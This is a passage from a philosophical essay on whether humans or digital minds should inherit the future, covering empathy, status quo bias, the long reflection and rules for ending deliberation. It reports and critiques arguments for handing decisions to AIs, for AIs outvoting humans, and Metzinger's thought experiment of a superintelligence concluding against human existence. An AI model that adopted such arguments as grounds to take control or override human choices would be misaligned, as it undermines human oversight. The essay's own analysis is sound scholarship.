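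Equal status doesn't settle who should inherit, either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to an exactly similar child. Ana can therefore regard a digital mind as her moral equal and still want the future to go to humans. In an earlier list, *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), Bostrom condemned "carbon-chauvinism" and then gave existing people a kind of priority, holding that their interests should guide the creation of new beings and that we should not create beings we expect to harm them.

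Many moral questions about minds unlike ours are unsettled. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an intelligent, self-aware machine that felt nothing would have any moral status. They also ask how to measure a four-year prison sentence for a mind that experiences 17 minutes in each second of ours. They suggest counting the time as the prisoner experiences it, but don't argue for this.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing the rules for such minds by imagining humans with the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit births, so a limit on how often digital minds may copy themselves need not be discriminatory. However, they warn against using every difference as an excuse to give digital minds less. Some differences might entitle a digital mind to more than a human. So once the minds in the two cases differ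 in function, (c) needs a separate argument, and any difference Ana finds could count for or against human heirs.

### When a preference is a bias

A designer might still suspect that Ana wants human heirs only because humans are what we happen to have. In *Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord check for this kind of bias by asking people who think raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks that would be bad too must explain why the present level is better than anything nearby. A quantity that can vary continuously usually has only a few such levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. If she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Their example is human intelligence, which many people oppose raising but hardly anyone wants to lower.

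To apply the test to Ana, we need a quantity that can change in either direction. We can use how far our heirs differ from us, but not the human share of civilization, which is already close to 100 per cent. Ana doesn't want heirs who are much less like present-day humans. If she also doesn't want them to be more like *Homo erectus*, she has to explain why evolution would have stopped at about the right place.

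Bostrom and Ord consider four possible objections to greater intelligence: evolution has already found the best level, the transition would be too burdensome, the change is too risky, or we have no duty to bring better-off people into existence. They reject all four. On risk, they imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans. The tribe could easily have pictured the dangers, but not benefits such as literature and humour.

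Ana can make better use of some of these explanations. Replacing humanity would be hard to undo, so it is riskier than a modest gain in intelligence. She can also appeal to a strong person-affecting view. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain a peak. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke 2016) argues that the test has fewer useful applications than Bostrom and Ord thought and that they overlooked one way of passing it. The test is therefore much less of a problem for someone who objects to D than for someone who objects to slightly more intelligent descendants.

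Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who appeal to risk or transition costs. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the harm. Surely we should use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were. Nobody would add fresh poison to stop this. So it seems the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

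We can construct a similar case for succession, in which a plague halves the human birth rate and a government creates digital citizens to fill the empty places. Decades later, fertility recovers. Most people would be horrified if the government then deleted the digital citizens to restore an all-human population, which suggests that creating them would have been good even without the plague. But deleting them would harm people who exist, while never creating them would have harmed nobody. The water case has no such difference, because the same people are there throughout. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports living alongside digital minds rather than being replaced by them.

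A bolder reply is that attachment to what exists is a value, so the designer should not remove it. Nebel defends this using Cohen's principle of keeping what already has value. On that principle, Ana need not claim that present-day humans are at a peak. She has a reason to stay put because moving in either direction would destroy something valuable, though stronger reasons could outweigh it.

Two of Nebel's examples show how far the principle extends. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has ten more. He has good reason to wish he had kept the first ones, even if the new ones are just as delightful. In the other example, a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without cost or accidents. If driving on the right were slightly better, refusing out of loyalty to the left would be silly, because there is nothing to cherish in driving on the left. Someone who calls Ana's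 preference a bias thinks human inheritance is like the side of the road, while Ana thinks it is more like Job's children. If the designer filters out status quo bias before the panel meets, the panel never gets to consider who is right.

### The better forest

An opponent of AI succession defends this kind of attachment with a parable. A man walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace it with a greener forest of plastic plants and drones, with more birdsong. The walker says he likes real plants for their growth, variety and smell, and for the insects and rustling leaves. The successionist promises more of each and accuses him of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". The moral is that nobody can list everything that is good about a forest, let alone about love or happiness, so a replacement that scores higher on every listed item may still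 lose something important. This is a difficulty for procedures that require general principles, because a general principle about what to promote needs such a list.

Some readers were unconvinced. One called plastic a feeble idea of a better forest, and described a better one with living trees the size of redwoods, soil and worms on branches 200 feet up, peaches, walnuts, glowing mushrooms and no ticks. This reader would happily replace many ordinary forests with it, but not all, since variety is valuable too. The reader also pointed out that loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwood forest on America's West Coast, so the forest the walker loves may itself be a replacement. Another reader thought the successionist was clearly correct, and couldn't work out what the walker was supposed to believe.

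The imagined superforest is a good answer to the parable, but it supports the case for digital heirs less than it might seem, because it is still a forest of living trees. Its closest counterpart is a world of improved humans. Someone who favours D has to show that a feeling machine is more like a giant redwood than a plastic fern. The point about logging is harder for Ana to answer. People now live where Neanderthals once did, and few of us regret it enough to want the Neanderthals back in our place.

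### Do careful reasoners favour more welfare?

A designer might instead hope to settle the matter by experiment. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, people object to pushing the man off the footbridge because of a quick emotional reaction, and those who approve usually do so after slower calculation. If the theory is right, more reasoning should push a panel toward maximizing welfare, and so toward D if digital minds produce welfare more efficiently.

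Early results fitted the theory. In an experiment by Greene and colleagues, which *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reviews critically, some participants had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits while they considered dilemmas. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes other experiments in which memorizing dots or digits made such answers less common. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites evidence that utilitarian answers were more common among people with more working memory, people who enjoy hard thinking, and people who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, although researchers already disputed the last finding. *Cold or calculating?* also found the link with enjoying hard thinking, but it did not find the expected extra activity in brain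 areas associated with deliberation.

Other studies did not find these effects. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for 559 people who had to wait. This small difference goes against the theory, but it was not statistically significant. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of a distracting mental task. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* failed to reproduce the link with enjoying hard thinking, which had a correlation of 0.02 with scores on a scale of utilitarian attitudes (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

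Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 published results from 14,003 participants. Researchers had given the participants distracting tasks, tired them out, encouraged them to rely on intuition or on reasoning, or limited their time. The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts but was not statistically significant. The average for dilemmas like the footbridge, which many regard as the best test, was not significant either. Reflection may still have an effect, but these results suggest that it is too small or too variable to use in forecasting a panel's verdict. *Beyond Trolleyology* argues that the evidence looked more consistent than it was because researchers cited it selectively.

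The kind of reflection may also matter. In *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who considered the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral rules. This would help (a) if they see replacing humanity as breaking such a rule. According to the same article, the effect of time pressure has varied with the stakes, such as whether killing one person saves five or 500. The choice between H and D involves ratios at least as extreme as one to 500.

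Even a reliable shift on these dilemmas might not carry over to succession. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* that people who approved of such sacrifices tended to be more self-centred and to identify less with humanity as a whole, and showed no greater impartial concern for others. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* therefore measures willingness to harm some people for the sake of others separately from impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Shiller's proposal for a gradual, voluntary extinction kills nobody, so its appeal should depend mainly on impartial concern. People who enjoy hard thinking did not score higher on that either.

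## More empathy

If thinking hard doesn't make people care more about strangers, a designer could try to raise the panel's empathy directly. Few people would object, since a panel with no empathy would be alarming to put in charge of the future. But a person can become more empathetic in different ways, and these favour different heirs. She can feel more strongly, feel for more kinds of being, or let her feelings grow with the number of lives at stake.

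### Three ways to feel more

David Hume thought that sympathy passes feelings from one person to another, much as one vibrating string sets off others with the same tension. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he observed that it is strongest between people who are close or alike, such as relatives and neighbours. He thought we correct for this in our moral judgments by taking a more general point of view, though he admitted that our feelings often don't change to match.

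Adam Smith's account relies more on imagination. We put ourselves in another person's situation and feel what we think we would feel there, which may not be what that person feels. We pity a man who has lost his reason, even if he is laughing and singing, and we pity the dead. Such sympathy could extend to a machine that feels nothing, and it could mislead us about a digital mind that is content in conditions we would hate.

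Roderick Firth required his ideal observer to imagine everyone's experience vividly, a power he called omnipercipience. But the observer is also dispassionate, so it isn't clear whether it feels any pain when it imagines someone else's.

Suppose a dam produces enough electricity for only one of three uses. It can supply a town of 1,000 people, each of whom would lose 10 units of welfare if they had to leave. It can keep a million existing digital minds running, each of which would lose 1 unit if it stopped. Or it can start 100 million new digital minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 1 unit.

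A judge with stronger ordinary empathy will probably save the town. She knows what it is like to have a home and can see the faces of the people who would lose theirs, so she favors them even more over a rack of processors. A judge with wider empathy also cares about the existing digital minds, but each townsperson has ten times as much to lose. If she compares one individual with another, she may still choose the town or look for a way to share the electricity.

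If her empathy is also proportional, she will add up the losses, 10,000 units for the town and a million for the existing digital minds, and choose the digital minds. If she feels the same way about beings who might exist, the 100 million new minds have the most at stake, and she will disconnect everyone else to make room for them. Her empathy then leads to nearly the same choices as the total view.

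Empathy is an odd name for that last step. An uncreated mind has no feelings to share, and it will not be disappointed if nobody creates it. The judge can imagine the life it would have, but she needs a further reason to think that leaving it uncreated is a loss. A designer who asks for "boundless" empathy may therefore get the total view without arguing for it.

### An observer who feels all the suffering

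In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams asked what it would be like to share everyone's suffering at once. Utilitarians use the ideal observer to correct human sympathies, which weaken with distance in space, family, nation or species. Williams considered a simple version of the observer, who takes on all suffering equally and wants as little of it as possible. A person who shared that outlook would find every creature's pain as vivid as her own, and as closely connected with her reasons for acting. Williams thought that even a few seconds of this would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet if she could, and any other planet with as much suffering.

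This observer would not want humans, or digital minds capable of suffering, to inherit the future. It would not object to digital minds that could never suffer, but it would have no reason to create them, because it gives happiness no weight. If there were even a slight risk that they would suffer, it would prefer an empty universe.

Williams meant this as an argument against the model. He thought we should extend our sympathies, including to animals, but that being unable to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". He also pointed out that much of the suffering the observer sees comes from animals hurting each other, and he thought there was something crazy about the idea that we should police nature to prevent it.

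Grau quotes Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, who reply that Williams left out happiness. An observer who also felt every pleasure would want to destroy the world only if suffering outweighed happiness, and Singer says that only an extreme pessimist would assume this. Grau answers that an observer who resembled us at all would be in such torment that the pleasures would be little consolation. He compares this to a question in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would agree to make humanity happy if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no.

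The comparison has some force, but it rules out a great many futures. Suppose one life in a billion is horrific, whether the heirs are human or digital. The human future H, with 10 billion people, would contain about ten such lives, and the digital future D, with 10,000 billion minds, about 10,000. A judge who shared Alyosha's scruple would refuse to create either, and if forced to choose would probably prefer H because it contains fewer victims. Grau acknowledges that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists.

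An observer in torment is also poorly placed to judge whether life is worth living. A patient with a kidney stone may beg to die and be glad an hour later to be alive. A designer could keep the observer calm, as Firth did, but the observer's verdict would then depend on how the designer chose to weigh pain against pleasure.

### A machine that concludes against existence

Compassion might also lead a calm judge to oppose existence. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that respects human values and understands human minds far better than we do. It discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they realize, and that biological lives almost always contain more bad than good. It also notices that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, which most people sense when they think it more important to help someone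 in pain than to make a happy person happier. It infers that humans value minimizing suffering above maximizing happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

Humans in the scenario can't accept this because they have what Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on living whether or not it serves their interests. The machine wouldn't have to kill anyone, because anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children. The result would resemble Shiller's gradual extinction, possibly without the artificial successors.

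Metzinger presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. He says the premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, or the machine might make it false by redesigning our brains, though wild animals would still suffer.

The scenario has mixed implications for digital heirs. The machine's conclusion covers every future self-conscious being on Earth. Metzinger has long called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness, partly because people could make vast numbers of copies of a suffering mind. He says a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence, but wonders whether it might have solved the problem of suffering for itself. If it could build other minds that never suffered, its argument would give it no reason to object to them or to build them.

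In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor argues that the outcome depends on how the machine's creators define ethics. If they had it infer people's values from their behaviour, it would see that people cling to life and never conclude that this was a bias. If they had it work out what people would want if they were better informed and more principled, it would have to resolve conflicts within each person, which it could do in many ways. Gloor also objects to counting only suffering and happiness, because people's goals and sources of meaning matter too.

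According to Gloor, we might accept the verdict if the machine could persuade us by argument, without trickery. Otherwise the creators must decide in advance whether the machine may ever treat the wish to exist as a bias, a choice much like whether to filter out status quo bias. Removing the wish before deliberation begins takes away one of the panel's main reasons for wanting any heirs, while protecting it makes Metzinger's conclusion almost impossible to reach, however compassionate the machine is.

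### What moves people's concern for AI

A real panel would start with ordinary human empathy, and researchers have begun to study how it responds to AI. In the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) collected 3,500 responses from American adults in 2021 and 2023 and found high moral concern for AI well-being. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that this concern rose significantly between those years.

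Support for banning the development of sentient AI also rose, from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in late 2024. People can be concerned for sentient machines and still not want anyone to build them, perhaps because they fear the machines would be harmed or would be dangerous. The 2024 figure comes from a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people, described in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). The article compares this sample with 1,510 users of Prolific, a platform that many researchers use to recruit participants. The Prolific users had less moral concern for AI, and demographic differences did not explain the gap.

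*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) tested which features matter most. Each of 1,163 American Prolific users saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose the one in each pair that it would be more wrong to harm. The table shows how much more likely participants were to choose an AI with a feature than one without it. For features that came in degrees, it compares AIs that had the feature to a great extent with AIs that lacked it.

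| Feature of the AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Has a robot-like body | 6.6 |

*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) reviews earlier research, which also found that a human-like appearance increases moral concern. Yet a human-like body is poor evidence that a machine can feel. Trying to avoid damage is arguably better evidence, but it increased moral concern only about half as much as acting on moral judgments did. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and reserve most of their concern for machines that seem well disposed toward them. Participants may also have taken emotional expressions as signs of real feelings, because the descriptions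 mentioned only behaviour and appearance.

Telling people that a machine has feelings changes their view of that machine far more than their moral concern for AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants. In the largest, with 1,451 American adults, some participants read about an AI called Corion that felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. Setting aside the effects of Corion's autonomy, which the experimenters also varied, this description explained about 49 per cent of the variation in how much of a mind participants thought Corion had, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in their moral consideration for AI. The moral questions were about AI in general, however, and a description of one AI is a weak reason to change one's mind about all of them.

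Asking people to imagine an AI's point of view may not help much either. This exercise can improve attitudes between human groups, and Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested it with animals and AIs in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*. An early version of the paper, *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Groups*, reports no overall effect on moral attitudes toward either. The exercise did improve attitudes indirectly, through mechanisms known from research on human groups, but staying objective had separate benefits that offset the improvement.

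These results suggest that ordinary empathy responds largely to outward signs, which could be a serious problem if most digital minds don't display them. The median expert surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* estimated that only 10 per cent of digital minds will be designed specifically for social interaction with humans, though about a third expected a majority. A digital mind that checks invoices may have no face or voice to attract sympathy, while a company could give both to an AI companion that feels nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing machines to evoke reactions that fit their moral status, but designers can do this only if they know what that status is.

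### Understanding instead of shared feeling

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a bad guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy favours people who are attractive or similar to us, and doesn't respond to how many people are affected. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which participants who imagined the feelings of a fatally ill girl were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more.

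If empathy draws a panel's attention to individuals, its verdict on succession could go either way, depending on who appears before it. One grandmother who expects to be the last speaker of her language might move the panel more than a trillion digital minds would, but so might one charming digital mind that begs not to be switched off.

Bloom would replace empathy with compassion, which means caring about others without sharing their feelings, and would use reasoning to decide how to help. This could remove the advantage empathy gives the grandmother and the charming digital mind. But if the reasoning consists of adding up benefits, it leads back to proportional concern, which tends to favour whichever heirs are more numerous or easier to make happy. A panel could instead reason compassionately about what it owes to people who already exist, and side with them.

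A defender of empathy can reply that it also includes understanding what another being's life is like, and that evidence can correct this understanding. Suppose a panellist imagines a digital mind, paused for a year, waiting alone in the dark, and pities it. She can learn that no time passes for the mind while it is paused. She may still feel pity, but she will know that it rests on a mistake.

Bloom accepts that understanding is useful, but points out that swindlers and bullies have it too. A panellist could understand exactly how the last humans would feel and not care. So a designer who asks for understanding must still decide whom the panel should care about. Some factual errors are also much easier to correct than others. An engineer can check whether a digital mind was running last year, but nobody yet knows how to check whether it felt any enjoyment.

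## More time to reflect

A cautious panel might put off choosing between humans and digital minds until someone can tell whether machines enjoy anything. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer delay, the long reflection, which might last centuries or even a million years. A delay can still favour one side, because someone has to govern during it and decide when it ends.

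### The long reflection

*What is existential security?* summarizes the three-phase strategy from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, then carries out the long reflection, and only then works to achieve its potential. Existential security means that the total risk of extinction, or of a comparable permanent disaster, stays low across the whole future. This is demanding because small risks add up. In an example from *What is existential security?*, a civilization that lasts a trillion years must reduce its annual risk to one in 100 trillion to keep the total at about 1 per cent.

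Ordinary life would continue during the reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages in which Ord compares it to the Renaissance, which spanned several centuries and many fields. Only major irreversible steps would have to wait, each until people are confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming at. Ord also wants to keep as many options open as possible. He would make it very hard for a society to choose its own extinction, for instance by requiring a large supermajority, but would not rule it out, in case people "later come to realise our extinction would be for the best". Shiller's proposal that humans step aside could therefore be considered, but it would need far more than half the votes.

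Ideally, the reflection ends with a final answer about the best kind of future. In a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says this may be the true answer, if moral questions have one, or else the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection. If they can't converge, they should look for the best compromise between the remaining views, perhaps by dividing up the galaxies.

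In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined a longer process in which ten billion people debate for 10,000 years. In another, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested perhaps a million years. For a civilization that may last billions of years, he thinks 10,000 years is like a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. He points out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, and that we are probably making mistakes just as bad.

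He would begin with improvements that seem good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world and greater empathy. These improvements are less neutral about succession than he suggests, since vivid knowledge and wide empathy can both lead a panel to favor digital heirs. He also thought it would be "reckless" to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AIs supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people did the judging or handed it over very gradually.

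The first phase may settle questions that were meant for the reflection itself. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics object that nearly eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, the very decisions people were supposed to postpone. Succession raises a similar problem. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as a catastrophe to avoid. If disempowerment includes a handover to AI that people have agreed to, a civilization must make such a handover nearly impossible before it starts to reflect, which settles the question of control in advance. If it includes only takeovers without agreement, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as agreement.

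### Viatopia and its liberal critics

In his later work, MacAskill worries less about whether humanity survives than about how good the future will be if it does. He imagines an 80 per cent chance of survival, followed by a future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 per cent of the best achievable value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

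He doesn't think anyone can yet describe the best future, so he recommends aiming for "viatopia", a society that is well placed to find its way there. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, compares this to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up, but climb to higher ground to see more. A viatopia might have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, many open options and debates that better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one version of it.

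Nothing on that list requires humans to be in charge. In a part of *Better Futures* written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill notes that AI systems running society could reach a near-best future if they converged on the right moral view and acted on it. However, keeping options open favours humans in the meantime, because people who keep power can hand it over later but may be unable to take it back. Creating a trillion digital minds is also hard to reverse, because undoing it would mean killing them.

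Goldstein and Salib make the main objection to both proposals in *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 defence of democratically governed markets as the best institutions for the far future. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-hearted" liberalism, which sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. In their example against viatopia, a small group of well-meaning people could seize power and would then have a 20 per cent chance of reaching half the best achievable value, while democracy and markets would certainly reach 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it is the only option with any chance of a viatopia, which MacAskill formally defines by a threshold of 50 per cent. He could reply that the threshold is only a label and that one should still choose the option with the higher expected value.

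The objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year will be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. People who wanted to finish reflecting before such a change would have to prevent it, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. Hanson (2021) makes a related objection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In passages excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be too hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take a world government.

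Ord can answer that he would delay only bold and potentially irreversible actions. But control succession might not involve any. A tax office adopts an AI because it makes fewer mistakes, then a hospital and a court do the same, and after fifty years no humans remember how to run any of them. A period of reflection that delays only bold actions would let this happen. Preventing it would require regulating many ordinary offices, which is the kind of interference that liberals fear.

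Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies may already have been in a long reflection for centuries, in which case they are unsure what its supporters want to add. If liberal institutions continue, whether humans or AIs end up in control may depend on electoral law. AIs are easy to copy, so if each had one vote, their votes would soon far outnumber human votes. Goldstein and Salib discuss capping the AIs' share of the vote or limiting their reproduction. With a cap of 49 per cent, humans could keep a majority forever. Bentham's Bulldog sees AIs outvoting humans as one of the more promising routes to AI control, because it would follow from giving digital minds ordinary political rights.

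### What the extra centuries do

Adding time removes haste, which mostly helps humans keep control. One argument for handing decisions to AIs is that technology may soon change too fast for any human to keep up. If people agree to take no irreversible steps for a thousand years, much of that argument disappears. A slower pace could also protect digital minds, since a hurried government might pass permanent laws against them before anyone understood what they were.

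Time also lets arguments accumulate, which probably helps the case for digital minds. MacAskill's example of Aristotle fits a pattern in which people gradually lose their reasons for excluding slaves, foreigners and others from moral concern, and digital minds could be the next group they include. But this pattern supports including digital minds more than it supports replacing humans with them. Abolition was meant to give freed slaves a place beside their former masters, not to remove the masters. With more time, people could also find a better defence of loyalty to humanity, or evidence that the machines feel nothing.

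Values can also drift, meaning that they change for no good reason. Bentham's Bulldog expects the values that last to be the ones best at spreading. A digital mind that copies itself in minutes, with its values intact, can spread them much faster than a family can, so drift favours digital heirs wherever they are free to multiply. If the reflection keeps their numbers low, drift may favour humans instead. Hanson thinks that people who spent centuries in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper and even ideal, and would probably be reluctant to replace its inhabitants. One reader of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that most societies before the Industrial Revolution were extremely static, so humans may be well suited to such a life.

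Finally, a delay keeps the current holders of power, who are human, in charge. On the total view, the delay itself loses little value, because 10,000 years is a thousandth of one per cent of a billion. Their greater advantage is that they can decide who votes, what children learn and when the debate ends. Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, warns against assuming that our descendants will be careful altruists willing to change course. If they are, most bad futures have already been averted. A ruling family, or a company that owned the leading AI, could spend the same 10,000 years making its position permanent.

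### When to stop

The rule for ending the reflection can matter more than anything said during it. Suppose humans govern, a handover to AI is irreversible, and in each century there is a 1 per cent chance that the deliberators choose it, whether out of conviction, fear or boredom. The chance that they still haven't done so after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 centuries this is about 37 per cent, so the chance of a handover is about 63 per cent, whether or not it is a good idea. Over MacAskill's million years a handover is practically certain, because the deliberators can reconsider it after each rejection but can't undo it once they choose it.

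The result changes if the deliberators can also make human control permanent. If each century has a chance *p* of handover and *q* of permanent human control, the long-run chance of handover is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If both are 1 per cent, the two outcomes are equally likely. If permanent human control is a tenth as likely as handover in any century, the long-run chance of handover is 91 per cent. The table compares several rules after 100 centuries.

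| Rule for ending the reflection | Handover to AI | Permanent human control | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover possible in any century | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Either outcome possible in any century | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| One binding vote, in the hundredth century | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Handover needs approval in two successive centuries | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| As above, but one approval makes human control permanent | 0.6% | 63% | 36% |

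The chance of a handover ranges from 0.6 to 63 per cent depending on the rule, even though the deliberators are equally likely to favour one in any given century under every rule. Requiring a second approval a century later would help filter out passing moods, which rarely last that long. A good argument should still convince people then, so the handover would be delayed by only a hundred years. But the last row shows the effect of making only one side wait. Ord's supermajority requirement for extinction is similarly lopsided, though he has a reason, since a society that declines to die out this century can reconsider in the next.

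A steady 1 per cent is a crude assumption. If the chance halves every century, the total chance of handover never reaches 2 per cent. If the case for handover is good and people gradually come to see this, a single late vote might have an 80 per cent chance of approving it. A fixed end date therefore helps whichever side expects to be winning by then, while a rule that allows handover at any time helps supporters of handover, who need to win only once.

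The reflection might also never end, because, as Hanson points out, any small group can veto ending it if that requires a strong consensus. Humans would then keep control of the future without anyone having concluded that they should. In the discussion on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson says he would prefer even an unconstrained "Age of Em", his name for a world run by digital copies of human brains.

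### Small steps

Long deliberation is also path-dependent, meaning that its result can depend on what happens along the way. Imagine two towns founded by people with the same values. In their first century, one town puts AIs on its juries because they are fair, and the other bans them from its courts after one scandalous verdict. Each generation grows up with the system it inherits. After five thousand years of reflection, each town finds its own arrangement obviously right. More time won't necessarily lead them to agree, because the early choices influenced the people who did the later thinking.

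Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, has suggested a partial answer. People could take small steps, with those at each stage approving the next, instead of choosing a single idealization at the start. They might begin by removing the threat of extinction and the more destructive kinds of conflict, then let the slightly wiser people who result decide how to continue. Sensible people already treat large decisions this way, as when someone who is exhausted and angry sleeps before deciding whether to send a letter.

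Christiano admits that the method soon loses much of its value. Once a few steps have dealt with the most obvious faults, people still face hard questions about which idealization is best. He also concedes that even the simple steps are value-laden. A person has conflicting desires, and different ways of improving her can make different desires prevail. In a group, an early step can change the balance of power, even one that seems as neutral as ending war. If AI systems enforce the peace, they or their owners gain new authority, but if the peace depends on disarming those systems, human governments gain it instead.

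Even if each generation of deliberators approves the next step, the first generation might not approve of the result. If each step preserves 99 per cent of what the previous deliberators valued, a hundred steps preserve only 37 per cent. Ana's thousand generations would win approval at every step, though they end with no biological humans. Requiring approval only step by step therefore strongly favours digital heirs who arrive gradually over those who arrive all at once. A designer could also require every step to satisfy the first generation, but this would keep the reflection close to where it began, with humans in charge, and defeat much of its purpose.

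### Handing the reflection to AIs

In a guest essay published by Forethought in June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should eventually do the reflecting and make most high-stakes decisions. The main reasons given are that AIs could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and able to decide fast enough to manage a rapidly changing world. They could be more virtuous because their makers can aim for virtue, while evolution did not optimize people for it.

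Bentham's Bulldog thinks leaving humans in charge with AI advisers would be worse, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and most people would probably ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. On this view, giving humans a veto would be like letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But Carlsen and chess computers have records of wins, and no judge of whether humans or AI should inherit the future has a comparable record.

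Much of the argument rests on guesses about what is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog compares a world optimized for the right values, a world run as a compromise between reasonable values, and an unguided world, the expected result without a handoff. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise has less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The unguided world is then worth less than 1 per cent of the best one, so a handoff with a 1 per cent chance of producing the best world, and otherwise nothing of value, would be a better bet than no handoff. The essay doesn't recommend such a gamble, and a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing. People who value human self-government for its own sake have little reason to accept these figures.

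The essay's conditions for handing off are stricter than that calculation requires. Besides proving aligned, coherent and good at moral philosophy, the AIs should not want to lock in their current values. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given and have already done well at less important ones, such as running a company. Before the final handoff, there should be a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AIs.

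Most of these are qualities people would want in a human trustee. The test of philosophical ability is less neutral, because Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views people don't hold. An AI that agrees with ordinary opinion is therefore somewhat less likely to qualify, and ordinary opinion probably includes a preference for human heirs. As a safeguard against power grabs, governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before carrying it out. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the companies had trained their AIs in similar ways.

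Many people will worry most that the AIs' conclusions will be alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog has several replies besides the deal that leaves nearby space to current human values. One is that human values will change beyond recognition over millions of years anyway, unless someone locks them in, and few of us would want to live under values that the ancient Egyptians had made permanent. This is a good reply to people who want today's opinions to last forever, but a weaker one to people who care about who does the changing, just as a father may accept that his daughter will reject his religion but still object to a stranger's offer to replace her.

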